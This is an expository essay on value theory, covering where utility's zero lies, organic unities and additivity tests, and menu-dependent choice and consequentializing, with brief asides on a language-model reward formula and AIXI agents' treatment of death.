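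A geometric expectation depends on where zero lies. A reader of Garrabrant's essay gave the example of a coin toss that pays either 1 cent or $100. The geometric expectation of the two prizes is only $1, which is far too little for such a good bet. But someone who already has $1,000 would end up with either $1,000.01 or $1,100. The geometric expectation of their wealth is about $1,048.81, so the toss is worth almost $49 to them. The second calculation is the right one because it puts zero at ruin, whereas a prize of zero would only leave the person's wealth unchanged.

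Utility has no obvious equivalent of ruin. Eric Neyman, another commenter on the essay, objected that most things we might want to maximise can be negative. Someone replied that a bounded utility function can always be shifted until it is positive. Neyman then asked how far to shift it, since the choice of constant affects the decision.

An outcome with a utility of exactly zero causes a further problem, because any chance of it makes a gamble's geometric expectation zero. The essay *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* describes a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second inhabited Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. If utility is the number of inhabited Earths, the gamble's expected utility is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, which is slightly better than keeping the one we have. Its geometric expectation is 0, so a geometric maximiser refuses. This seems wise, but the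 maximiser would also refuse if the chance of destruction were one in a trillion, however many new Earths were on offer. So no gamble with any chance of extinction can be exactly as good as keeping one Earth, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

Moving zero removes this extreme caution. If we add 1 to every utility, extinction is worth 1, one Earth is worth 2 and two Earths are worth 3. The geometric maximiser still refuses the gamble at a 51% chance of success, but accepts it above about 63%. The theory has no rule for where to put zero.

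A commenter on that essay made a more basic objection. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, utility is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expected value an agent maximises, so averaging it another way makes no sense. The essay avoids this problem by using "utility" to mean how good an outcome is. Its author ends up ambivalent about the geometric method.

### Training a language model with a product

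*GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a product to train a language model. The reward for each answer was √(UL), where U was a score for the user's welfare and L was a score for the model's. Answer quality made up half of U, and the rest rewarded suitable length and short reasoning. Answer quality made up 40% of L, and the rest rewarded suitable length, a required format, and correct reasoning about payoffs. Despite its name, L measures how well the model did its job, whether or not the model can feel anything.

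Zhu and colleagues chose this formula partly for a property they call zero-dominance, which means that the reward is 0 if either score is 0. They also wanted the reward to rise whenever one score rises and the other doesn't fall. These requirements conflict at zero, because if U is 0, raising L from 0.2 to 0.9 leaves the reward at 0. Both scores must also be non-negative, which they ensured by choosing scales that start at 0. Before answering, however, the model estimated payoffs for itself and the user on a scale from about −5 to 5. Zhu and colleagues describe this step as maximising the geometric mean, but their training prompt told the model to maximise the sum, which was safer because payoffs could be negative.

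They trained a small model on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety, and compared √(UL) with an equally weighted sum of U and L. The model trained on √(UL) scored higher on √(UL) for all four kinds of task, for example 0.500 against 0.426 in mathematics. This is unsurprising, because the training rewarded it. Its accuracy in mathematics, which is better evidence, was also higher, at 0.498 against 0.419. Human raters gave its answers an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate good answers. The raters did not assess the model trained on the sum, so their ratings do not show whether multiplying U and L helped.

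Zhu and colleagues call √(UL) "social welfare", but it includes only the user and the model. On the safety questions, the quality score penalises answers that comply with harmful requests, which protects other people indirectly, but neither score has a term for their welfare. Suppose a user asks for a persuasive review of a restaurant they have never visited, and the judge does not flag the request as harmful. A well-written review would raise both U and L, and the restaurant's loss would not count. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending the method to more than two parties in future work.

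### Adding people

The position of zero also matters when options contain different numbers of people. Two lives at 5 total 10, and five lives at 3 total 15. If we raise zero by 2, each life's number falls by 2. The totals become 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 × 1 = 5, so the smaller population is now better. Raising zero by c subtracts c once for each person, so the larger population's total falls by more, and the order switches when c passes 5/3.

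Total utilitarians put zero at the *neutral level*, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and prefer the population with the highest total. Derek Parfit pointed out that this implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger population whose lives are all barely worth living. If an excellent life has a value of 100 and a life barely worth living has a value of 1, ten billion excellent lives have a total of one trillion, and two trillion lives barely worth living have twice that.

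*Critical-level* utilitarians avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount from each life's value before adding the values up. With a critical level of 2, a life at 1 contributes −1, so no number of such lives can outweigh the excellent ones. An enormous population at 3 still can, but this is easier to accept if a life at 3 is reasonably good.

A positive critical level leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. With the same critical level of 2, a miserable life at −10 contributes −12 and thirteen lives at 1 together contribute −13, so it would be better to add one miserable person than thirteen people whose lives are worth living. Defenders reply that both additions make the world worse, so the theory never recommends creating a miserable person when it is possible to create nobody. This is true, but it doesn't explain why thirteen lives that are good for the people living them should be worse than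 one terrible life. Lowering the critical level to 0 brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, and lowering it further means that adding some bad lives improves the world.

Another option is to use a range of critical levels and call one population better than another only if its total is higher at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 2, five lives at 3 have a higher total than two lives at 5 at the bottom of the range, but a lower total at the top. Neither population is better, and they aren't equally good. This ranking is incomplete, so no single value function can represent it, but a family of functions can, with one for each critical level.

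The range also leads to a weaker version of the Sadistic Conclusion. One life at −10 is no longer better than thirteen lives at 1, but it isn't worse either. A defender could say that lives within the range are neither good, bad nor exactly neutral for the people living them. The theory then no longer implies that a miserable life is no worse than several good ones, but it requires a whole band of lives outside the usual three categories.

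### Ending a process

The number of time steps can have the same effect as the number of people in a population. Suppose an agent receives a reward at every step until it stops, and nothing afterwards. If the reward is 1 per step, ten more steps are worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent continues. If the reward is −1, ten more steps are worth −10, so it stops. The rewards differ by a constant of 2 per step, which wouldn't affect the agent's choice if every run had the same length.

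Designers can overlook the effect of where zero lies. Suppose a designer wants a robot to leave a maze quickly, so they give it −1 per step and 10 for reaching the exit. If the exit is 20 steps away, the robot gets a total of −10 for reaching it. If it can instead end the run by falling into a pit after 2 steps, it gets −2, so the pit is the better option.

AIXI is an idealized reinforcement learning agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI itself. Its probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where dying means making no more observations and taking no more actions. They proved that the agent behaves as if death led to a state with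 a reward of 0 forever, although nobody chose that value for death.

An agent that knows its true environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are between 0 and 1, but will choose it whenever it can if its rewards are all negative. Martin and colleagues suggested that designers could use negative rewards as a "tripwire", so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it became superintelligent. They acknowledged that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous and would need a safe way to destroy itself. They also warned that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI.

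*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the process before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the agent always takes the risky action, the chance of surviving also halves at each step, so the total is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, and the safe action is better. But if we subtract 1 from both rewards, the safe action is worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the agent should take the risk.

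Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions that score whole histories instead of adding up rewards. If missing probability means death, the designer has to choose a utility for every history that ends early, so the value of death is no longer implicitly 0. But they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. It could instead reflect ignorance, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions. For this interpretation, they consider a cautious kind of average called a Choquet integral. When a history breaks off, the integral assigns it the value of its worst possible continuation. Adding a constant to every reward shifts that value too, so the agent's choices stay the same.

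### What could fix the zero?

The simplest solution is to keep giving the robot a reward for each step after the run ends. Every run then has the same number of steps, so a constant added to every reward cancels when runs are compared. The designer still has to decide how bad the pit is compared with walking around the maze, but that decision doesn't depend on where zero lies.

The same approach works for populations in principle. If we score each population as a whole, adding a constant to every score doesn't change how they compare, so a value function with the right verdicts can exist wherever we put zero. Writing it down is harder, because we usually build a population's score from the scores of individual lives, and then we need to know which lives raise the total.

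Lee argues in *The Neutrality of Life* that a life is worth living exactly when the good things in it outweigh the bad. Thomas Nagel thought that being alive is itself good, so a life could be worth living even if it contained somewhat more bad than good. Lee asks how this extra value depends on the length of a life. If every year adds the same amount, an endless life of only neutral experience is better than an excellent life of normal length. If every life gets the same fixed bonus, a life of one minute of agony can be worth living, as long as the agony is less bad than the bonus is good. If the bonus is large enough to make a mildly bad life of 73 years worth living, that minute could be about 38 million times as bad as an average minute of the longer life. Lee argues that every version of Nagel's view has one of these two kinds of consequence, so being alive must have zero value in itself.

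The argument seems strong, but we would still need to know which experiences are neutral before we could balance the good ones against the bad. Lee's zero also concerns what is good for the person living the life, so a critical-level utilitarian could accept it and still think that adding a life slightly above zero makes the world worse.

Where to put zero depends on what it is used for. For multiplying utilities, Garrabrant suggests setting zero at an achievable "default world", so that everyone can do at least that well at the same time. For judging one's own efforts, LaVictoire sets zero at how the world would go if a random person of a similar kind took one's place. LaVictoire rejected the present state of the world as zero because, if things are getting worse anyway, even someone who helps a great deal will see the world fall below it.

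These zeros can be far apart for the same person. If negotiations over food aid fail, a starving person goes on starving. That fallback may be well below the neutral level but above the worst state imaginable. With the fallback as zero, any food counts as a gain, and the Nash product gives their hunger no further weight. If zero is the neutral level instead, their utility may be negative in every available outcome, which would make the product useless.

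## Can the worth of a part depend on the whole?

Adding up the values of separate lives assumes that each life contributes the same amount whatever the others are like. G. E. Moore warned against this kind of assumption in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of what its parts would be worth on their own, and he called such wholes "organic".

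Moore's first example is the awareness of a beautiful object. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, or perhaps none. Awareness can't be worth much on its own either, since being aware of something dull has little value. But Moore thought that being aware of something beautiful was very valuable, worth far more than the sum of the values that the object and the awareness have separately.

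Combining things can also make them worse. In *The Ideal*, the book's last chapter, Moore discusses cruelty, which involves enjoying other people's pain. If pleasure always added value, a torturer who enjoys the work would make the world slightly better than one who is bored by it. Moore thought that, for the same amount of pain, more delight makes things worse. He argued that the pain alone can't explain this judgment, because we judge the case more harshly as the delight increases, even though the pain stays the same.

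Adding a second bad thing may even improve matters, as Moore argues about retributive punishment in *The Ideal*. Suppose a person's wickedness has a value of −10, the pain of punishment has a value of −4, and their combination adds 6. The total is −8, which is less bad than the −10 of unpunished wickedness. Moore accepts that too much pain would outweigh this benefit. If the pain were −9, the total would be −13. Someone who rejects retribution will reject this example, but can still accept the general principle.

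Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes a similar claim about whole lives, which is that a life that keeps getting better is better than one that keeps getting worse, even if the values of the days have the same sum. Some philosophers accept this, but a sceptic can reply that improvement is good only for its effects, such as giving people hope. This reply is less convincing for cruelty, because Moore asks us to imagine a universe containing only cruel minds, whose delight can't affect anything else.

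### Where the extra value goes

Suppose an onlooker watches a skater attempt a jump, and we value the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Skater lands the jump | Skater breaks a wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Onlooker is unmoved | 0 | −10 |
| Onlooker is delighted | 5 | −12 |

The onlooker's delight is worth 5 when the skater lands the jump. If we added that 5 to the −10 for the injury, the total for delight at the injury would be −5. The table has −12 instead, which leaves a difference of 7 to explain.

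Moore would say that the delight is still worth 5 and the injury −10, but their combination adds −7. He held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own internal properties, so the delight can't lose value because of what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* writes the total as a + b + c, where a and b are the values of the parts and c is the extra value of the whole.

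Alternatively, the value of the delight could change from 5 to −2, which gives −2 − 10 = −12 without any extra term. Immanuel Kant treated happiness this way, as good only when the happy person has a good will. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, showed that the two approaches can always reach the same totals, because any value that Moore gives to the combination can go to one of the parts instead.

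*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) separates *final* value from *intrinsic* value, which are easy to confuse. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and not just as a means to something else. It has intrinsic value if its value comes from the thing itself, and not from some other source. Shelly Kagan's example of a thing with final but not intrinsic value is a pen that belonged to Abraham Lincoln. A collector might value the pen for its own sake, but wouldn't value an identical pen with a different history.

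In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) went further and argued that even intrinsic value can vary with context. His argument relies on a link between values and reasons. Moore has to say that the delight at the broken wrist is still worth 5, although nobody seems to have any reason to want it. Dancy is also a holist about reasons, which means he thinks a fact that favours an act in one situation may count against it, or not count at all, in another.

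Dancy could also get −12 by keeping the delight at 5 and lowering the injury to −17. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* points out that he therefore needs to explain why the delight changes value and the pain doesn't, while Moore can assign the badness to the combination. Campbell Brown defended Moore in *Two kinds of holism about values*, partly because Dancy's approach gives the same thing more values than it needs. Guy Fletcher replied that this advantage is illusory. In the skater example, neither approach is simpler, since both need three numbers (5, −10 and −7 for Moore, and 5, −2 and −10 for Dancy).

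The choice between these views can still affect which feelings seem appropriate. If deserved pain becomes good, we should simply be glad when a criminal suffers. If it is still bad but forms part of a better whole, we should feel some sorrow as well as satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this mixed response the better one. But an agent that only has to choose the best outcome needs to know only the total value of each outcome.

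### A test for additivity

A value function can give the right totals on either view because it scores whole outcomes, which is all that consequentialism requires, as Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011). For an outcome with two features, x and y, we can write

V(x, y) = v(x) + v(y) + c(x, y),

where each feature has its own scale of values and c is the value of the combination. Any function of two features can take this form, because c can make up whatever difference is left. The function is *additive* if we can choose the values of the features so that c is always zero.

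We can test for this without knowing the values of the separate features. A function of two features is additive exactly when

V(a, b) + V(a′, b′) = V(a, b′) + V(a′, b)

for all levels a and a′ of the first feature and all levels b and b′ of the second. If c is always zero, each side contains the values of a, a′, b and b′ once, so the two sides must be equal.

In the skater example, let a be delight, a′ indifference, b a successful jump and b′ a broken wrist. The left side is 5 + (−10) = −5, and the right side is −12 + 0 = −12. The sides differ by 7, so the function isn't additive.

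Moving the zero point doesn't affect the test, because it adds the same constant twice to each side. Other changes of scale can affect it. If two people can each have a utility of 2 or 4, the Nash product fails the test, since 2 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 20 but 2 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 16. The logarithm of the product passes, because it is the sum of the logarithms of the two utilities. It also ranks outcomes in the same order as the product, so we can treat the product as additive if we only need to rank outcomes, not calculate expected values under risk. No change of scale would make the skater example pass, because delight improves one outcome and worsens the other.

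The same test applies to weighing reasons. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, discusses John Horty's example of deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home, but the heat is easier to bear when it rains. Suppose you should run if it is hot and rainy or cool and dry, but not if it is only hot or only rainy. If running scores at least zero when you should run and below zero when you shouldn't, the scores for "hot and rainy" and "cool and dry" add up to at least zero, while those for "hot and dry" and "cool and rainy" add up to less than zero. An additive function would make these two sums equal, so no weights for heat and rain can produce the right verdict in all four cases.

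### Separability and the choice of parts

If we have only a ranking of outcomes, we can ask whether it is *separable*. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a weak and a strong version of separability. A ranking is weakly separable if the order of one feature's levels never depends on the other features. The skater example violates weak separability, and a preference for equality can too. Suppose you prefer four friends to have pleasures of 2, 2, 2 and 2 rather than 2, 2, 2 and 8, but also prefer them to have 8, 8, 8 and 8 rather than 8, 8, 8 and 2. Whether you want the last friend to have 2 or 8 then depends on what the others have.

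Strong separability requires the same independence for groups of features. Suppose you are looking for a flat. At £500 a month you prefer 50 square metres in the centre to 40 by the beach, but at £400 you prefer the beach. You might still always prefer a larger flat if everything else is the same, but your ranking of combinations of size and location depends on the rent. In 1960, Gérard Debreu proved that a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes with at least three relevant features has an additive representation exactly when it is strongly separable. (An infinite number of possible outcomes requires a further technical condition.)

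One reason to assume separability is that if you want happiness for its own sake, more of it should be an improvement whenever everything else you care about stays the same. If it isn't, perhaps you have misidentified what you care about and should choose different features.

The choice of features also matters because an additive function can count the same thing more than once. Suppose you give a central flat +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for rent, and a suburban flat −2, +3 and −1. The suburban flat wins, 0 to −2. The location scores already include the short commute and later mornings that come with living centrally. If you also list these two advantages separately, at +1 each for the central flat and −1 each for the suburban one, you count them twice and the central flat wins, 0 to −2.

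In the skater example, we could restore additivity by treating "delight at a successful jump" and "delight at an injury" as two different features. Michael Zimmerman, whose argument Heathwood describes, thinks that only being pleased about something in particular can have value, because simply being pleased is too unspecific.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that suitable parts always exist. One of his examples uses Kant's view that happiness is good for virtuous people to have but bad for vicious people to have. The four outcomes have these values:

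- A virtuous person is happy: 6
- A virtuous person is unhappy: 4
- A vicious person is unhappy: 2
- A vicious person is happy: 0

This function isn't additive in virtue and happiness, because 6 + 2 is not equal to 4 + 0. But Brown's method makes it additive by using less natural parts. It gives "virtuous or unhappy" a value of 4, "virtuous or happy" 2, "vicious or happy" 0, and "vicious or unhappy" −2. The first three are true of someone who is virtuous and happy, so the total is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. The totals for the other three combinations of virtue or vice with happiness or unhappiness are also correct.

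Brown concludes that additivity alone places no restriction on the values of whole outcomes. But his method uses as many parts as there are outcomes, and we can't calculate the values of the parts until we know the value of every outcome. The method therefore loses the main practical advantage of an additive function, which is that it needs far fewer numbers than a list of every outcome's value.

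### How many numbers a value function needs

Ten independent yes-or-no features can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If the features can interact in any way, a value function needs a separate number for each combination. An additive function needs at most 20 numbers, one for each possible answer about each feature. Eleven are enough if we record the value of the outcome where every answer is "no" and how much each "yes" changes it.

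A compromise is to add a term for each pair of features. These terms can represent an interaction between delight and injury, but not one that requires three or more features.

| Yes-or-no features | Additive | With a term for every pair | Any interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 31 | 466 | 1,073,741,824 |

With 30 features, there are too many outcomes for anyone to write down a separate value for each, or to learn each value from its own example. If a function of ten features is additive, 11 well-chosen examples are enough to work out the other 1,013 values. But if it could have any form, the last value could still be anything even after 1,023 examples. The learner therefore has to assume some structure, and that assumption determines the values of outcomes nobody has checked.

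Suppose a learner knows every value in the skater table except the one for delight at a broken wrist. An additive function fits the three known values perfectly and predicts −5 for the missing one. It therefore ranks delight at the injury above indifference, and the learner cannot detect the mistake from the data. Engineers who train reward models on human judgements face the same risk.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

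Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In 1975, James Rachels compared a man who drowns his cousin with a man who sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and lets him die. The two seem equally bad. Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, and so can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

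Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that such inferences assume additivity. Let a be killing, a′ letting die, and b the circumstances of the two cousins. The comparison measures

V(a, b) − V(a′, b) = v(a) − v(a′) + c(a, b) − c(a′, b).

The last two terms depend on the circumstances. The difference could be zero when both men want their cousins dead, but large when a doctor is treating a patient who has asked to die. The case of the cousins therefore can't settle whether active euthanasia is worse than passive euthanasia, and neither can a pair of cases where killing is clearly worse than letting die.

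Comparing more pairs gives better evidence, but a single feature out of ten has 2⁹ = 512 pairs to compare, one for each combination of the other nine.

Defenders of additive models can reply that the right features don't interact. Keeling cites Roger Crisp's suggestion that moral theorists should look for properties whose contributions we can safely add. In the example about running, heat and rain might matter only because they cause discomfort, and discomfort might always count equally against running.

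A better reply is that an additive model can be useful even if it is only approximately true. Suppose skaters break a wrist in one jump out of ten, whether or not the onlooker is delighted. On average, delight changes the value of the outcome by 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 4.3. If we use 4.3 as the weight for delight, we are wrong by only 0.7 in nine cases out of ten.

An additive model also makes better use of limited data. If we have 100 judgements about outcomes with ten binary features, more than 90% of the 1,024 combinations have no judgement. An additive model can use all 100 judgements to estimate 11 numbers. It may therefore predict better than a more flexible model, even if the features interact a little.

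The average is reliable only if the share of jumps that end in injury stays the same. If skaters broke their wrists in more than five out of seven jumps, the average value of delight would be negative, although none of the values in the table would have changed. Even at one injury in ten jumps, the model gets the injury case wrong, because it still scores the outcome higher when the onlooker is delighted.

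If we know about this problem, we can fix it by adding a term for delight at an injury. With ten features there are only 45 pairs, so we could check each pair for interactions. Allowing for every interaction among three or more features would take another 968 numbers.

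## Can the worth of an option depend on who chooses and what else is on offer?

In the skater example, the worth of the onlooker's delight depended on what happened to the skater, but each complete outcome had a single value. Good manners seem to require an outcome's value to vary with the other options available. Suppose a host offers you a big, a medium and a small piece of cake. Taking the biggest piece would be greedy, but you can politely take the medium or the small one. If another guest has already taken the big piece, the medium piece is the biggest left, and you can politely take only the small one.

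No ranking of the pieces fits both verdicts. In the first case, politeness permits both the medium and the small piece, so a value function v would need v(medium) = v(small). In the second case, the small piece must rank above the medium one, so v would need v(small) > v(medium). This is an example of *menu dependence*, in which the ranking of two options changes with the other options available.

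The cake is Sen's example. Economists often assume that someone willing to choose an option from a long menu will also be willing to choose it from any shorter menu that contains it. A polite guest breaks this rule by taking the medium piece only when a larger one is on offer, but being polite isn't irrational. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

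The menu can also affect a choice by changing the probabilities of the outcomes while their values stay the same. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a customer who chooses salmon when a restaurant seems to offer only salmon and steak, but switches to steak on learning that snails and frogs' legs are also available. The customer takes the frogs' legs as a sign of a good kitchen. Suppose a good steak is worth 10, salmon 6 and a bad steak 2. If the chance of a good steak is 1/4, ordering steak has an expected utility of 4, so salmon is better. If the frogs' legs raise that chance to 3/4, steak has an expected utility of 8 and is the better choice. This explanation doesn't work for the cake, because the guest can already see all the pieces.

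### Including the act of choosing

Sen later distinguished two ways to describe an outcome. A *culmination outcome* is only the final result, such as having the medium piece of cake. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the result came about, such as who chose it and what they turned down. Sen's example is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. You might be delighted if the host led you to it, but not want to rush over and take it yourself. You end up in the chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ in who chose the chair for you.

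A value function can represent politeness if it scores comprehensive outcomes. For example, it can assign 0 to taking the biggest piece on offer and 1 to taking any other piece. When there are three pieces, the big one scores 0 and the other two score 1. When only the medium and small pieces are on offer, the medium one scores 0 and the small one scores 1. In both cases, the polite choices get the highest score.

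The umbrella example used the same method of adding whatever matters to the description of the outcome. Adding the weather seems harmless because it affects how pleasant the stroll is. Adding the rejected options is more controversial because they never become part of the world.

### Brown's three conditions

Brown worked out which moral theories fit a single ranking if nobody redescribes the outcomes. In his model, each option is a whole possible world, and a moral theory sorts the options in every choice into right and wrong. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds whose highest-ranked available options are always the right ones. He proved that a theory passes this test if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

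- *Agent neutrality*: if two people face the same options, the same options are right for both.
- *No moral dilemmas*: in every choice, at least one option is right.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is wrong whenever x is available.

A single ranking satisfies all three. It doesn't depend on who is choosing, any finite set of options has at least one at the top, and if x ranks above y in one choice, it does so in every other.

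To prove the converse, we build the ranking from choices between two options. Let x rank at least as high as y if x is right when only x and y are available. Since there are no moral dilemmas, at least one of the two must be right, so the ranking is complete.

We also need to show that the ranking is transitive. Suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, but z ranks strictly above x. Then x is wrong when only x and z are available, and by dominance it is also wrong when all three are. If y were right among the three, dominance would make x wrong in a choice between x and y, which contradicts our assumption that x ranks at least as high as y. So y is wrong as well. By the same argument z is wrong, so all three options are wrong. That would be a moral dilemma, so transitivity can't fail.

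Each condition excludes some familiar theories. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates the first condition. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking a promise of his own. Many people think Abe should keep his promise. But if Bert faced a choice between the same two outcomes, they would think he should keep his own promise, which means choosing the outcome in which Abe breaks his. On this view, the right option depends on who is choosing, which violates agent neutrality.

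Counting broken promises as bad in themselves doesn't help. Two broken promises are worse than one, so a function that only counted them would rank Abe breaking his promise above keeping it.

Theories with absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition. Suppose it is always wrong to break a promise, and someone has promised to be in two different places at noon. Whatever they do will be wrong. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggested representing dilemmas with a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Every option is then worse than some alternative. But, as in Sen's example of the two readers, no value function can represent the cycle.

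An incomplete ranking doesn't produce dilemmas either, if we accept Brown's account of what it means to be one of the best. Suppose he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You later decide that the cathedral and Stonehenge are impressive in such different ways that neither is more impressive, but they aren't equally impressive. He still kept his promise, because no sight is more impressive than the cathedral. By the same reasoning, an option is one of the best if no available option is better, and any finite menu contains at least one such option. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible, so he credits consequentialism for ruling them out.

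### Good enough

*Satisficing* theories violate dominance. They permit any option that is good enough, even if a better one is available. In Brown's example, an option is right if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 100 (right) | 100 (right) |
| Second option | 80 (wrong) | 80 (right) |
| Third option | 120 (right) | 60 (wrong) |
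| Least welfare that is good enough | 96 | 80 |

The first two options are the same in both situations. In situation 1, the first is right and the second is wrong, so by dominance the second should be wrong whenever the first is available. But in situation 2 both are right. The cake example violates dominance in the same way, because taking the medium piece is wrong when the small piece is the only alternative but right when there is also a third piece.

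The Pareto test can also violate dominance if we use it as a complete theory of what is right. Suppose an official refuses to compare the owner's gains with the laundry's losses, and forbids an output only if another available output would be better for one business and no worse for the other. The two businesses can't pay each other, and the available outputs are 4, 6 and 7. The official permits 4 and 6 but forbids 7, because an output of 6 gives the owner more profit and does less damage to the laundry. If 6 becomes unavailable, the official permits 7, because the owner prefers it to 4. This violates dominance because 4, which was permitted when 7 was forbidden, is still available.

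An incomplete ranking can represent this official's verdicts. It ranks 6 above 7 and leaves 4 unranked against both, and the official permits every output that no available output outranks. A value function can't do the same, because it would have to give 4 a number, and that number would settle how 4 compares with 6 and 7.

### One ranking for each person

If the right option depends on who is choosing, we can give each person their own *agent-relative* ranking. Suppose Abe's value function subtracts 3 for each promise he breaks and 1 for each promise someone else breaks. Breaking his own promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs subtracts 3, while keeping it subtracts 2, so Abe keeps his promise. Bert's and Carl's functions have the same form, each with the larger penalty for breaking his own promises.

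This seems less artificial if we think of the rankings as describing what each person should prefer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people. If your child is in the smaller group, you should presumably hope that Sergio saves that group, even if you think he ought to save the larger one. Defenders of agent-relative rankings similarly argue that Abe has a reason to care more about his own promises than about Bert's, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

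The weights still have some odd consequences. With a penalty of 3, Abe should break his promise if this would stop four other people from breaking theirs. If he must never break it, however many other people this would stop, the penalty has to be infinite. He may also think it wrong to break a promise today to stop himself from breaking two tomorrow. His function then has to give more weight to today's promises than to tomorrow's, so it has to change every day.

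Brown objects that agent-relative theories have no single thing, "the good", that everyone should maximise. Combining everyone's rankings into a single ranking of world-person pairs does not solve this, because nobody ever has to choose between "this world, for Abe" and "that world, for Bert". We could rank pairs involving different people in any order relative to each other without changing a verdict, so many combined rankings would fit, whereas Brown's definition requires exactly one.

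This is a good reason to use "consequentialism" more narrowly, but it doesn't prevent Abe from using a value function. Utility functions are never unique anyway, since we can always rescale them. But we lose a shared goal, and this loss can make everyone worse off by their own standards.

Suppose Abe needs Bert's car to keep two promises, and Bert needs Abe's van to keep two promises. Whoever lends his vehicle will have to break one promise of his own that requires it. Each man subtracts 3 for every promise he breaks and 1 for every promise the other breaks. The table lists Abe's total first.

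| | Bert lends his car | Bert refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Abe lends his van | −4, −4 | −9, −3 |
| Abe refuses | −3, −9 | −8, −8 |

Abe does better by refusing whatever Bert does, since −3 is better than −4 and −8 is better than −9. The same is true for Bert. If both refuse, each breaks two promises and gets −8, whereas each would get −4 if both lent their vehicles. Each refusal makes things worse for the other man, much as the dye works does for the laundry, even though both men are trying to act morally. If they both used a function that counted all broken promises equally, each would lend, because breaking one promise would keep two others from being broken.

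Some theories need more than one ranking for the same person. Suppose you have a severe headache and one aspirin, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin would reduce the total pain more, but most people think you may give it away. Theodore Sider's "self/other utilitarianism" permits this by ranking outcomes twice, once by everybody's welfare and once by the welfare of everybody except you. An option is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin ranks higher on the first and giving it away ranks higher on the second, so both are permissible.

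A single function could give the two options equal scores, but if the stranger's headache were slightly milder, the scores would no longer be equal and the function would not permit you to give the aspirin away. As Brown points out, Sider's theory also violates dominance.

### When redescription explains nothing

Instead of using several rankings, we could redescribe the options, as we did for the cake. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that this always works if we put enough into the descriptions. Replace each option with a pair that consists of the option and the entire context of the choice. "The medium piece, chosen when all three were on offer" is then a different option from "the medium piece, chosen when only two were on offer". Each pair can occur in only one context, so no two choices can ever conflict. To represent any set of verdicts, we give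 1 to every pair that is right in its context and 0 to every pair that is wrong. If the context includes the identity of the chooser, the same method covers Abe's promise. (It can't represent a dilemma, because with only zeros on the menu, every option would count as the best.)

The method avoids Brown's result because Brown assumes that any set of worlds could be a menu. "The medium piece, chosen when a bigger one was on offer" can be an option only if there is a bigger piece, so some of the menus his proof requires can't exist. He acknowledges that limiting his theory to realistic choices might also make more theories count as consequentialist.

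Dietrich and List consider the resulting value function uninformative because it only restates the verdicts. The same method would work just as well for a rule that permitted the smallest piece on Tuesdays and the biggest on other days. The function also can't guide us in new cases. If the host brings out a fourth, even bigger piece, it has no entries for the new menu. The function that gives 0 to the biggest piece on offer and 1 to the rest applies to the new menu without changes.

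The difference grows quickly with the number of pieces. Ten pieces of different sizes can form 1,023 menus, which give 5,120 pairs of a piece and a menu that contains it. The uninformative function needs a number for each pair, while the function for politeness needs two numbers and a description of what makes a choice greedy.

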